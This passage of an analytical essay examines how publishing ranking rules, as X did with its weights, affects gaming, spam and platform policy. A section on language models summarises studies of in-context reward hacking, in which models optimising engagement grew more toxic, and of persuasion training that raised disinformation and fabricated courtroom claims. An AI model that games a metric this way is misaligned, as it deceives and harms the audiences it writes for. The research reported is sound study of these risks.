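Critics mostly object that the releases are incomplete. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubts that publishing part of the code can settle accusations of favouritism while the role of the Grok model remains unclear. The August weights address only part of this objection, because the predictions they combine still come from Grok.

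X published a trained model that people can run. Onyx Digital Intelligence notes that it is a small demonstration version, and that X's documentation describes the model in use as larger. Someone could test drafts on the small model and hope that the real one would score them similarly. They could not prove that X treated a particular post fairly, because nobody outside the company can confirm that the published code matches what X runs. This limits both gaming and supervision, but probably supervision more, because a spammer only needs the small model to be right fairly often, while someone investigating favouritism needs to know what X's actual system did.

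After the 2023 release, readers found code that measured how often the feed showed posts from particular groups of users, and Twitter deleted it from the public version. CSMaP relays a joke that this was futile because copies were already in circulation. Readers could not tell from the deletion whether Twitter had stopped taking the measurements.

X has updated its published weights more often than its critics sometimes acknowledge. The weights file changed soon after release, although Social Media Today wrote in August that Musk had promised regular updates in 2023 and never delivered any. Since August 2026, X has published revisions often enough for Mick to track the weight for "not interested" through five values. Shao and colleagues showed that users who respond to an outdated rule can cause more errors than users who know the current one. Frequent updates therefore matter if X wants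 honest creators to benefit, though they also let people who game the feed adjust just as quickly.

### Measuring the effect on what people post

The responses so far show that many people wanted to use the weights, but they don't show how many changed their posts or whether the changes worked. Growth advice was already common before August. Simply comparing posts from before and after 13 August would be misleading, because X released the weights to everyone at once and has since changed its ranking, spam labels and reports. News events and the season also affect what people post.

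A more careful study could look for behaviour that only the weights would explain, by comparing how many posts ask readers to copy the link with how many ask for likes. If requests to copy links rose sharply in the days after 13 August while requests for likes stayed level, the published weights would be a likely cause, especially if the same creators didn't start making such requests on other platforms. Kerkhof's study of YouTube's ten-minute threshold took a similar approach. The comparison would still measure attempts to game the feed, not whether they succeeded.

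Under the Hood allows a much better comparison because X gave the early version to a random selection of eligible accounts, leaving the rest as a control group. X could compare how often the two groups received spam labels in the following months, and have people judge whether the posts had improved without knowing which group each author was in. If labels fell, those judgments would show whether the reports had led authors to write better posts or only to avoid the classifier.

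Outsiders don't have the list of accounts in the test, but they could instead compare accounts just above and below the age limit. A 13-month-old account can get a report and an 11-month-old one can't, though the two are probably similar in most other ways. The ten-post rule would be less useful, because people can publish an extra post or two to qualify. Either comparison would measure only the effect of seeing one's own labels, since everyone could read the weights.

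## Language models that write to raise a score

Creators who use language models to read X's code can also use them to write posts aimed at a higher score. Someone who wants to game a feed can give a model the published rule, ask for fifty versions of a post, try some of them from different accounts and use the results to write the next batch. This takes hours by hand, but a model can do it in minutes for very little money.

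### Cheaper gaming and honest authors

In the earlier threshold example, authors were willing to raise their scores by up to 20 points. If a language model halves the effort needed per point, from 0.5 to 0.25, they will raise them by up to 40. At a threshold of 60, the platform then wrongly recommends 40% of all authors instead of 20%. At a threshold of 80, it wrongly recommends 20% instead of none.

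To get back to zero errors, the platform has to raise the threshold to 100. Nearly every deserving author then has to inflate their score, at an average cost of 5. Before the language model was available, the threshold was 80 and the average cost was 2.50. Deserving authors now spend twice as much in total, even though each point costs half as much, because they need so many more points.

The change is larger for people who send messages in bulk. Suppose a spam reply costs 10 cents of someone's time and a new customer is worth $10. Spamming is then worthwhile only if at least one reply in 100 brings in a customer. If a model writes the reply for a tenth of a cent, one in 10,000 is enough.

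Models make honest improvement easier too. The cook could ask one to find a missing step in the recipe or rewrite a confusing instruction. By Kleinberg and Raghavan's reasoning, people's choices depend on the relative effort of gaming and improving, so a model that halves both might change little. But a model can add "Agree or disagree?" to a post in a second, and it can't test the recipe, so models have probably reduced the effort of gaming more than the effort of improving.

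### Revising posts for engagement

In an early experiment by Pan and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 acted as a Twitter agent and revised its tweets to get more engagement. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tweets became more toxic. Nobody had asked for toxicity or retrained the model between rounds. Pan and colleagues called this in-context reward hacking, in which a model uses only the feedback in its prompt to pursue a measurable goal at the expense of things its instructions left out.

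Wan and colleagues repeated the task with four models that are now well behind the best ones. Toxicity rose in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, 69% with Qwen2.5-72B, 76% with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama-3.1-405B. If toxicity drifted at random, it would rise in about half of the runs, so the 55% for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence of a rise by itself, although the model's toxicity did trend upward on average by more than chance would explain.

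The researchers also tested a remedy in which the model first listed safety limits for the task, then wrote and recombined several drafts. A second model chose among them for both safety and effectiveness. With GPT-4, toxicity rose in only 37% of runs while engagement scores kept rising, so on this task, at least, a writer could gain engagement without becoming more toxic.

### Training on what an audience prefers

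In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) retrained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on an audience's choices. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different biographies said which they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on both messages. The models had no score or rule to work from.

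The table shows the share of messages with each problem, before training and after training with comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
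| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in social media posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

After training, Qwen's social media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, but its rate of disinformation nearly tripled. In one case, the death toll of a bombing was at least 78, and a trained model gave it as 80. Llama's posts also won more often after training, but they contained less disinformation. Both models had instructions to be truthful.

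The paper's abstract pairs two of its best-known figures, a 4.9% gain in vote share and a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but they come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively. Llama's own disinformation rose by 26%, so the conclusion that disinformation rises along with vote share still holds. It is less certain for other audiences. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, populism and misrepresentation still increased on average, but disinformation in campaign messages did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

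The comments are roughly like a platform explaining its decisions. Models trained with the comments won slightly more often on average than models that learned only from the winners, and the two methods had similar effects on harmful content overall.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, using a fixed list of evidence. After each of three arguments, a simulated juror reported the chance that it would convict. The model could see this figure in the conversation, and training rewarded the model for raising it. With a sceptical juror who started at 10%, one model reached an average of 59% before training and 96% afterwards. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

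Logical argument was also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not depend on how the model persuaded the juror. The trained models became worse at recognising their own fabrications, so asking a model to check its own draft may not catch them. The design can't separate the effect of seeing the figure from the effect of training on it. Training would probably have produced many of the fabrications even if the prosecutor had never seen the figure.

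### Competing for rank

On a search page or a feed, a writer also has to beat other writers who are adapting. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) built a contest in which several models edit short documents over repeated rounds to rank first for a query. The ranking function is secret, and the models see only the order of the documents. They had some models write many versions of a document, then trained those models to favour the kind that ranked highest over the kind that ranked lowest.

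These models consistently beat models that had only received instructions and recent rankings. They also kept their advantage under ranking functions they had not trained on, which suggests that a platform could not remove it just by switching rankers. Each contest began with a document that human annotators had already judged highly relevant, so much of the gain probably came from fitting the text to the ranker's scoring.

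*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave the writer something closer to a rule. In each of 20 rounds, a language model ranked documents that answered the same query. A statistical model compared the top tenth with the rest on 25 features, such as length and the number of quotations, and picked the five that best separated the two groups. Another language model then rewrote a random selection of the lower-ranked documents, about 29% each round, to resemble the top tenth on those five features.

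The quality of the documents barely changed in most of the six subject areas, but resemblance to the winners became a worse guide to quality in all of them. In news, the correlation between resemblance and quality fell from 0.16 to 0.06. When the rewriter aimed for randomly chosen features instead, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.19. This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, since a measure that was already only weakly related to quality became less so without the documents getting much worse.

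The rewriter was also told to keep the facts and invent nothing, and another model that later checked its rewrites found fabrication in only 3.4% of them. A model told to add headings may be less likely to fabricate than one that has learned to win by any means. If so, disclosing harmless features could do less damage than disclosing only results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

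Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, simulated a web in which an AI assistant chooses sites by reading the sites' own short descriptions of themselves. Ten of the 100 sites used a language model to revise their descriptions after each day. The model had access only to the requests its own site had received and whether the assistant had cited the site's documents, not to the selection rule or the other sites' descriptions.

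After 60 days of replayed search requests, the ten sites had 48.6% more exposure than they would have had with fixed descriptions, and the quality of the assistant's choices was 1.25 points lower. Unsupported claims stayed in the descriptions because they still attracted requests. The descriptions barely changed in the last 20 days, so the market had settled into this worse state.

Guo and colleagues then changed the rule so that the assistant gave credit to sites whose documents it had cited for similar requests, and passed over sites that had revised their descriptions but repeatedly delivered nothing useful. The assistant made better choices than it had with fixed descriptions, and the sites kept most of their extra exposure. The rule was as secret as before, so the improvement came from a better proxy.

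### What simulated judges can show

| Study | What the writing model had to go on | What judged the writing |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Feedback on its earlier posts | GPT-3.5 |
| El and Zou | Which message won, in one version with comments | GPT-4o mini, playing 20 people |
| Wei and colleagues | The juror's stated chance of convicting | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
| Mordo and colleagues | The order of competing documents | Search ranking functions |
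| Gao and colleagues | Five features to change, inferred from rankings | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Guo and colleagues | Its own site's requests and citations | DeepSeek V4-Flash |

None of these models had access to the actual scoring rule, so the experiments can't show how much worse gaming would get if a platform published it. But they do show that models can learn to win using only the results, which weakens the case for keeping the rule secret.

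The judges were all software, which matters most for the studies of persuasion. A simulated customer who reads a false claim that a watch case is silicone can't order the watch and discover the error. Simulated voters don't remember a candidate's past lies or unfollow the candidate. El and Zou add that a simulated audience may prefer messages that sound like its own writing.

They also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost the same advantage it had with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that the persuasion works on people, but the participants only said which product they would rather buy, and nobody tested the campaign messages or the social media posts on people.

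Software judges are less of a problem in the studies of ranking, because search engines and feeds also use models to choose what people see. But the competitors in these studies may not behave realistically. In *CHASE*, every writer copies the current winners and ignores what rivals might do next. The ranker also never changes, whereas X revised its weights repeatedly within four months.

### X's campaign against chatbot replies

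X spent much of 2026 fighting accounts that used language models to post replies. In January it cut off apps such as Kaito, which rewarded people for posting on X, according to BeInCrypto. In February it restricted the interface that lets programs post. X said people were using it to fill conversations with model-written spam, according to Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* (2026). Since then, a program can use the interface to reply to a post only if the poster has mentioned or quoted its account, PiunikaWeb reported.

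These steps made spamming harder. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, a 2026 paper on gaming costs, cites evidence that a platform's design choices can also make gaming easier. An open interface for automated replies is a clear example.

X was still suspending spam bots in April, at a rate of up to 208 a minute, according to its head of product, Nikita Bier (Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026)). In July it removed another 42,000 accounts that were automating replies with chatbots (The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026)). In posts collected by Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, Bier wrote that most of these accounts posted "thought-leadership slop" about AI to build an audience and attract paid promotion from AI companies. The accounts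 were therefore probably trying to raise their follower count, which advertisers can see as easily as X can.

One spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time because X had blocked the previous one. Some spammers had used X's own model, Grok, to write their replies until X blocked that too. Bier said X took 12 to 18 hours to respond, compared with months under the old Twitter. A fast response makes gaming less profitable even if X hides nothing, because each new method works for less time before spammers have to find another.

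All this happened before X published its ranking weights or offered label reports in August, so neither could have caused it. Spammers could learn a lot just by watching which accounts survived. But some of X's code was already public, and Bier joked that some spammers knew the codebase as well as X's own staff, so publishing that code may have helped them a little.

The figures come from X, and removals don't show how much spam got through. X also wrongly flagged at least one user's account as spam, and restored it about 12 hours after the user asked for a review.

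Language models also help platforms find abuse. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X used Grok to identify creators who solicited engagement to get a share of its revenue. In October, X began making flagged accounts pass a test to prove that a person runs them, according to *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (MediaPost, 2026). If the test works, someone with a thousand flagged accounts will need a person to pass it a thousand times, even if a language model writes all the posts.

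### A score X gives to automated writers

X deliberately gives a score to language models that write Community Notes, the corrections that appear under misleading posts. People have been able to use software to write these notes since July 2025. Before submitting a note, the software can send X a draft and get back a "claim opinion score", according to X's *Community Notes* documentation. Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes a bot that submits only notes that pass this check.

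A bot could revise a draft until its score was high enough, whether or not the note became more useful. But human raters decide which notes the public sees, and they can reject a note that merely scores well. Eight automated writers wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator.

X could check its records for gaming. If bots were writing only to raise their scores, their drafts would score higher over time, but raters would not find the notes more helpful.

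## Ways to disclose a score that leave less to game

X gives note-writing software an immediate score for each draft, so a bot can test whether an edit raises the score. A platform can make such a score harder to game by rounding it, delaying it, limiting how often people can check it or adding noise. It can also explain its decisions without revealing the weights, or change the weights so that people gain less by gaming.

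### Bands, delay and limits on checking

A platform that shows a band, such as 60 to 80, hides the effect of most small edits. Suppose each hashtag lowers the score of a cook's recipe by 3 points. If X showed exact scores, the cook could learn this by deleting one hashtag. With bands 20 points wide, deleting one would change the band only about 15% of the time. But a spammer could pad a draft until its score was just below a boundary, where a small improvement would change the band.

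Bands also hide progress from honest people. In the Munich trust game, players who saw only a grade returned less money than players who also saw the score behind it. This is the most direct evidence on bands, and it counts against them, though the players had no easy way to fake a good score. Bands do more harm if they also determine how the platform treats people, because people then have a reason to game their scores to cross each boundary. A platform can avoid this by showing bands but ranking posts on the exact score.

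Delaying results slows down trial and error. Someone can find a hidden threshold between 60 and 100 in six attempts if each attempt is based on the last result. That would take half a year if results arrived once a month, as in X's label reports. But someone with 40 accounts can test 40 different scores at once and find the threshold in the first month. Delay also has a drawback for honest users, because an author whose post X has mislabelled may find out too late to do anything about it.

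A score can also respond slowly to what people do. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, describe a pricing model by Bonatti and Cisternas in which firms see a summary of each customer's past behaviour. The firms learn more about customers' real tastes if the summary gives less weight to recent behaviour, because customers then have less reason to distort their behaviour. But when someone really changes, the score takes longer to reflect it.

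Limiting how many times an author can check a score works much like delay. With three checks instead of six, an author could narrow the hidden threshold only to a 5-point range. The limit has to apply to each person, since OpenWeb's commenters could get around a per-comment limit by starting a new comment. Strict limits also hurt honest writers whom the classifier misjudges twice, so these writers need a way to reach a human moderator. The support for limits is mainly this kind of arithmetic, because the trials of draft warnings did not compare different limits.

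### Noise

Adding random noise to the displayed score gives little protection if people can check repeatedly, because the noise averages out. If each displayed score is typically off by 5 points, the average of 25 checks is typically off by only 1. The platform could show the same noisy number whenever someone checks the same draft, but a spammer could get a new number by moving a comma.

Adding noise to the decision itself can remove the reason to game. In the earlier example, posts of 60 or more deserve recommendation, a recommendation is worth 10 to the author, and each added point costs 0.5. Suppose the platform announces that it will draw a random threshold between 50 and 70 for each post. Each added point in that range then raises the chance of a recommendation by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.5, the same as the point costs, so nobody gains by inflating a score. The platform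 misjudges 5% of authors on average, compared with 10% at a published threshold of 70, and deserving authors spend nothing on raising their scores. Frankel and Kartik cite a paper by Braverman and Garg that argues for random decisions on the same two grounds, accuracy and lower gaming costs.

With a random threshold, some honest authors near the cutoff miss out by chance. A post that scores 65 deserves a recommendation but has a 25% chance of missing it, and the platform can give its author no reason except chance. Randomness also rewards reposting. A post that scores 55 has a 25% chance of a recommendation each time, so an author who posts it five times has a 76% chance of getting at least one. Random thresholds would therefore suit a yearly grant competition better than a feed.

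### Reasons without weights

A platform can tell people what lowered their score without telling them by how much. X might tell the cook that the hashtags and the shop link lowered the score, but not which lowered it more. This prevents gaming only if people need the exact weights to do it, and they may not.

*How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) asked language models, including GPT-4.1, how people should divide their effort among the features a classifier scores, without giving the models the exact scoring function. In most of the five settings, simulated people who followed the advice still raised their scores as much as people in the standard theoretical model. The models sometimes recommended more effort than the reward was worth, so hiding the function led to wasted effort but did little to stop people from raising their scores. Giving reasons without a score also seems to be enough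 for many honest users. When Reddit's posting guidance told people which rule they had broken, more of their posts stayed up.

A platform can also disclose only the features that people can't easily fake, such as account age. This should cause little gaming under Cofone and Strandburg's four prerequisites, and the Kenyan experiment showed that a company can measure how hard each feature is to change. But the features the platform keeps secret still affect the score. If hashtags trigger the spam label and X discloses only the role of account age, the cook learns nothing useful.

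Different people may also know about different features. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021) models groups who each see part of a rule and respond to the weights they infer from it. In one example with three features, one group sees features 1 and 3, and the other sees 2 and 3. If all three matter equally to quality and are equally hard to improve, the rule that raises total quality most gives feature 3 twice the weight of each of the others, because both groups will work on it. A platform that discloses only some features should probably rely more on those that everyone can see.

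A platform could instead drop the gameable features from its rule, which would leave it with less to hide. *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (2020) tested this on an artificial dataset. Dropping the features raised the error rate from 10.3% to 28.0% before anyone responded to the rule. Once people had responded, the error rate was 35.2%, hardly better than the 35.8% of an ordinary classifier. Two methods that took people's likely responses into account had error rates of 24.1% and 20.6%. These results depend on the designer knowing which features people can improve and which they can only manipulate.

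### Giving gameable features less weight

Frankel and Kartik explain why a reduced weight can be better than either full weight or none. In their model, the platform wants to know each person's natural score, the one they would have if nobody had a reason to game. People differ in how well they can game, and they do more of it when the score counts for more. In a simple version:

observed score = natural score + weight × gaming ability

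estimated quality = weight × observed score + a constant

Suppose one author has a natural score 20 points above average, and a second has an average natural score but 20 points more gaming ability than usual. With a weight of 1, the platform rates both 20 points above average. With a weight of 0.6, it rates the first author 12 points above average, which is 60% of the deserved advantage. The second author now inflates by only 12 points more than usual, and the platform counts 60% of that, so the unearned advantage falls to 7.2 points, or 36% of what it was.

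The next table applies the same formulas to a population in which natural scores and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. Error is measured as the average squared error divided by the average squared error if the platform ignored the score.

| How the platform chooses the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assumes that nobody will game | 1 | 1.00 |
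| Refits until the weight matches the new data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Allows in advance for how people will respond | 0.59 | 0.29 |

In this example, trusting the score completely is as bad as ignoring it. Refitting removes most of the error, but Frankel and Kartik proved that the best weight is lower than the one where refitting stops. At that stopping point, the estimate fits the data as well as it can, so lowering the weight slightly barely worsens the fit. But it reduces gaming straight away, which makes the score more informative. The extra gain here is modest, about 9% of the error that remains after refitting.

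The best weight is also hard to keep. Once the platform uses 0.59, people game less, and refitting the model to the new data gives a weight of 0.74. An engineer would take this for an easy gain in accuracy, and after a few more refits the weight would be back at 0.68. Competition creates the same pressure. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that deliberately underused credit data would be at a disadvantage to its rivals, so they suggest a government might have to intervene.

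A separate scoring company could help with this problem. Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents*, as Frankel and Kartik summarise it, studies an intermediary that combines several features into one number and passes it to a decision-maker. The intermediary can commit to a formula, but the decision-maker uses the number however seems best at the time. Hiding the separate features from a lender protects the formula, because a lender who sees only a credit score can rescale it but can't restore the weight of one feature that the scorer has underweighted. Ball also finds that, under certain conditions, a decision-maker who could commit would respond less to every feature than one who keeps refitting.

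Lower weights do disadvantage honest people. The better author in the example gets credit for only 12 of 20 points. Frankel and Kartik also treat every response as gaming, so their model leaves out people who would have improved if the feature had counted for more. The main field evidence for lower weights comes from the Kenyan experiment, which also gave people little chance to improve.

### When telling people part of the rule works best

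*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), by Cohen and co-authors, is about how much a platform should reveal about a rule it has already chosen. People start with beliefs about what the rule might be, and the platform can truthfully rule out some possibilities. In the simplest setup, people have a test score they can raise, and larger increases take more effort. The platform gains nothing from setting a threshold below the true standard, since people can inflate their scores.

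Suppose the platform uses a threshold of 70, and authors initially think that 60, 70, 80 and 90 are equally likely.

| What the platform tells authors | Who gets recommended | Wrong decisions | Average spent by deserving authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Authors from 65 up | 5% | 0.47 |
| The threshold is 70 or 90 | Authors from 60 up | 0% | 1.25 |
| The threshold is 70 | Authors from 50 up | 10% | 0.63 |

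If the platform discloses nothing, reaching the next possible threshold raises an author's chances by only 25 percentage points, which is worth 2.5. Authors therefore add at most 5 points, and deserving authors who score between 60 and 65 fall short. If the platform announces a threshold of 70, authors add up to 20 points, and undeserving authors who score between 50 and 60 get recommended. If it says the threshold is either 70 or 90, reaching 70 gives an even chance of a recommendation, which is worth 5. Authors then add up to 10 points, which lets all the deserving authors reach 70 but none of the undeserving ones.

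Partial disclosure works better here than secrecy or full disclosure because uncertainty discourages people far from the threshold more than people close to it. Secrecy creates so much uncertainty that some deserving authors don't try hard enough. Full disclosure leaves no uncertainty to discourage anyone. The platform could also avoid errors by publishing a threshold of 80, but deserving authors would then spend 2.50 on average, twice the 1.25 they spend under partial disclosure. Some of that 1.25 is still wasted, because authors between 80 and 90 raise their scores to 90 unnecessarily.

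The example works only if authors take the statement at face value. If the threshold were 90, saying "70 or 90" would lead to errors for 20% of authors, compared with 10% for saying "90", so a platform that wanted accuracy would say "90". Authors who worked this out would read "70 or 90" as 70, and the advantage would disappear. To keep it, the platform would have to commit to a form of disclosure before setting the threshold, for instance by always publishing the same kind of range.

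### What EU law requires

EU law also requires partial disclosure, though its purpose is to let people understand and challenge decisions. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform must send a user a statement of reasons only if it restricts their post because the post is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The statement need not include a score or a weight, but it must be sent by the date the restriction begins, so the platform can't delay it to slow down gaming. If X shows the cook's recipe to few people because its model predicts few replies, X does not have to send the cook a statement.

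Article 27 covers ordinary ranking of this kind. A platform must name the criteria that matter most, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change them. The article has no exception that lets a platform withhold this information to prevent gaming, but it requires so little detail that a platform may not need one.

Article 5 of the EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation creates a similar duty towards businesses that sell through online marketplaces or depend on search engines. Companies need not disclose their algorithms, or any information that would "with reasonable certainty" let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. A general worry about gaming isn't enough to justify withholding information. If businesses can pay for a better ranking, the company must also explain how paying affects the ranking.

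All three articles were still in force in early December 2026, but Article 5 may be repealed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. It would repeal the platform-to-business regulation and keep only a few of its provisions, not including Article 5, until the end of 2032. The Commission reasoned that the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, already cover most of the same matters. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, objected that the Digital Markets Act takes definitions from the regulation, such as that of a search engine, so legislators would have to renegotiate that act first.

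National governments have been more cautious. Their compromise text of May 2026 deletes other parts of the regulation but keeps Article 5 (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026). They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations on the final law can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The May text does not list the Digital Services Act among the laws it would amend, so the package should leave Articles 17 and 27 of that act unchanged.

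### Selling help with the score

Some companies warn lawmakers that transparency leads to gaming, while others sell users advice on how to do better. Sax and Wang call this "gaming-the-system-as-a-service". FICO's report, with its weights and simulator, costs $19.95 for data from one credit bureau or $59.85 for all three. In March 2020, Tinder announced Concierge, a service costing $20 to $50 a month in which staff would help people write better profiles. Tinder never launched it in that form but moved some of its features into paid memberships. Tinder's most expensive subscription lets people attach a note to a Super Like, which the company advertises as raising their "match-making potential by up to 25%".

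Sax and Wang mainly object that such services give a company a reason to keep its system obscure, since nobody pays for an explanation of something they already understand. They also object that the services favour people who can pay, and that companies may treat transparency as a product instead of a duty. The fairness objection is stronger for Tinder than for FICO, because a dating profile that moves up pushes others down, while a borrower who learns to pay on time takes nothing from other borrowers.

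The companies' best reply is that paid help differs from publishing a rule. A coach can suggest a clearer photo to one person and refuse to help a scammer. The company knows who bought the advice and can watch what they do with it. A fee of $20 a month also comes to $20,000 a month for someone running a thousand accounts. If a company builds a paid boost into its ranking, people who buy it are using the system as designed, so they aren't gaming it by Sax and Wang's own definition.

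This is a good defence of individual coaching, which is more like feedback on a single post than a published rule, but not of selling weights, because one buyer can post them online for everyone. A fee may also keep out the wrong people. A spammer who makes $100 a month from each account will pay $20, while the cook, who earns little from recipes, probably won't. It hardly matters to readers whether the company intended a paid boost like the one Twitter gave its subscribers.

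Sax and Wang's evidence is weak, however. They rely mainly on two cases, one of which never launched as announced, and don't show that either company made its system more obscure in order to sell advice. Companies also have an ordinary reason to charge for coaching, since it takes staff time. That doesn't apply to a written list of what counts, which costs almost nothing to copy. If a company sells such a list but won't give it free to users whose identity it has checked, preventing gaming can't be the reason, because paying customers could use the list to game the system just as easily.
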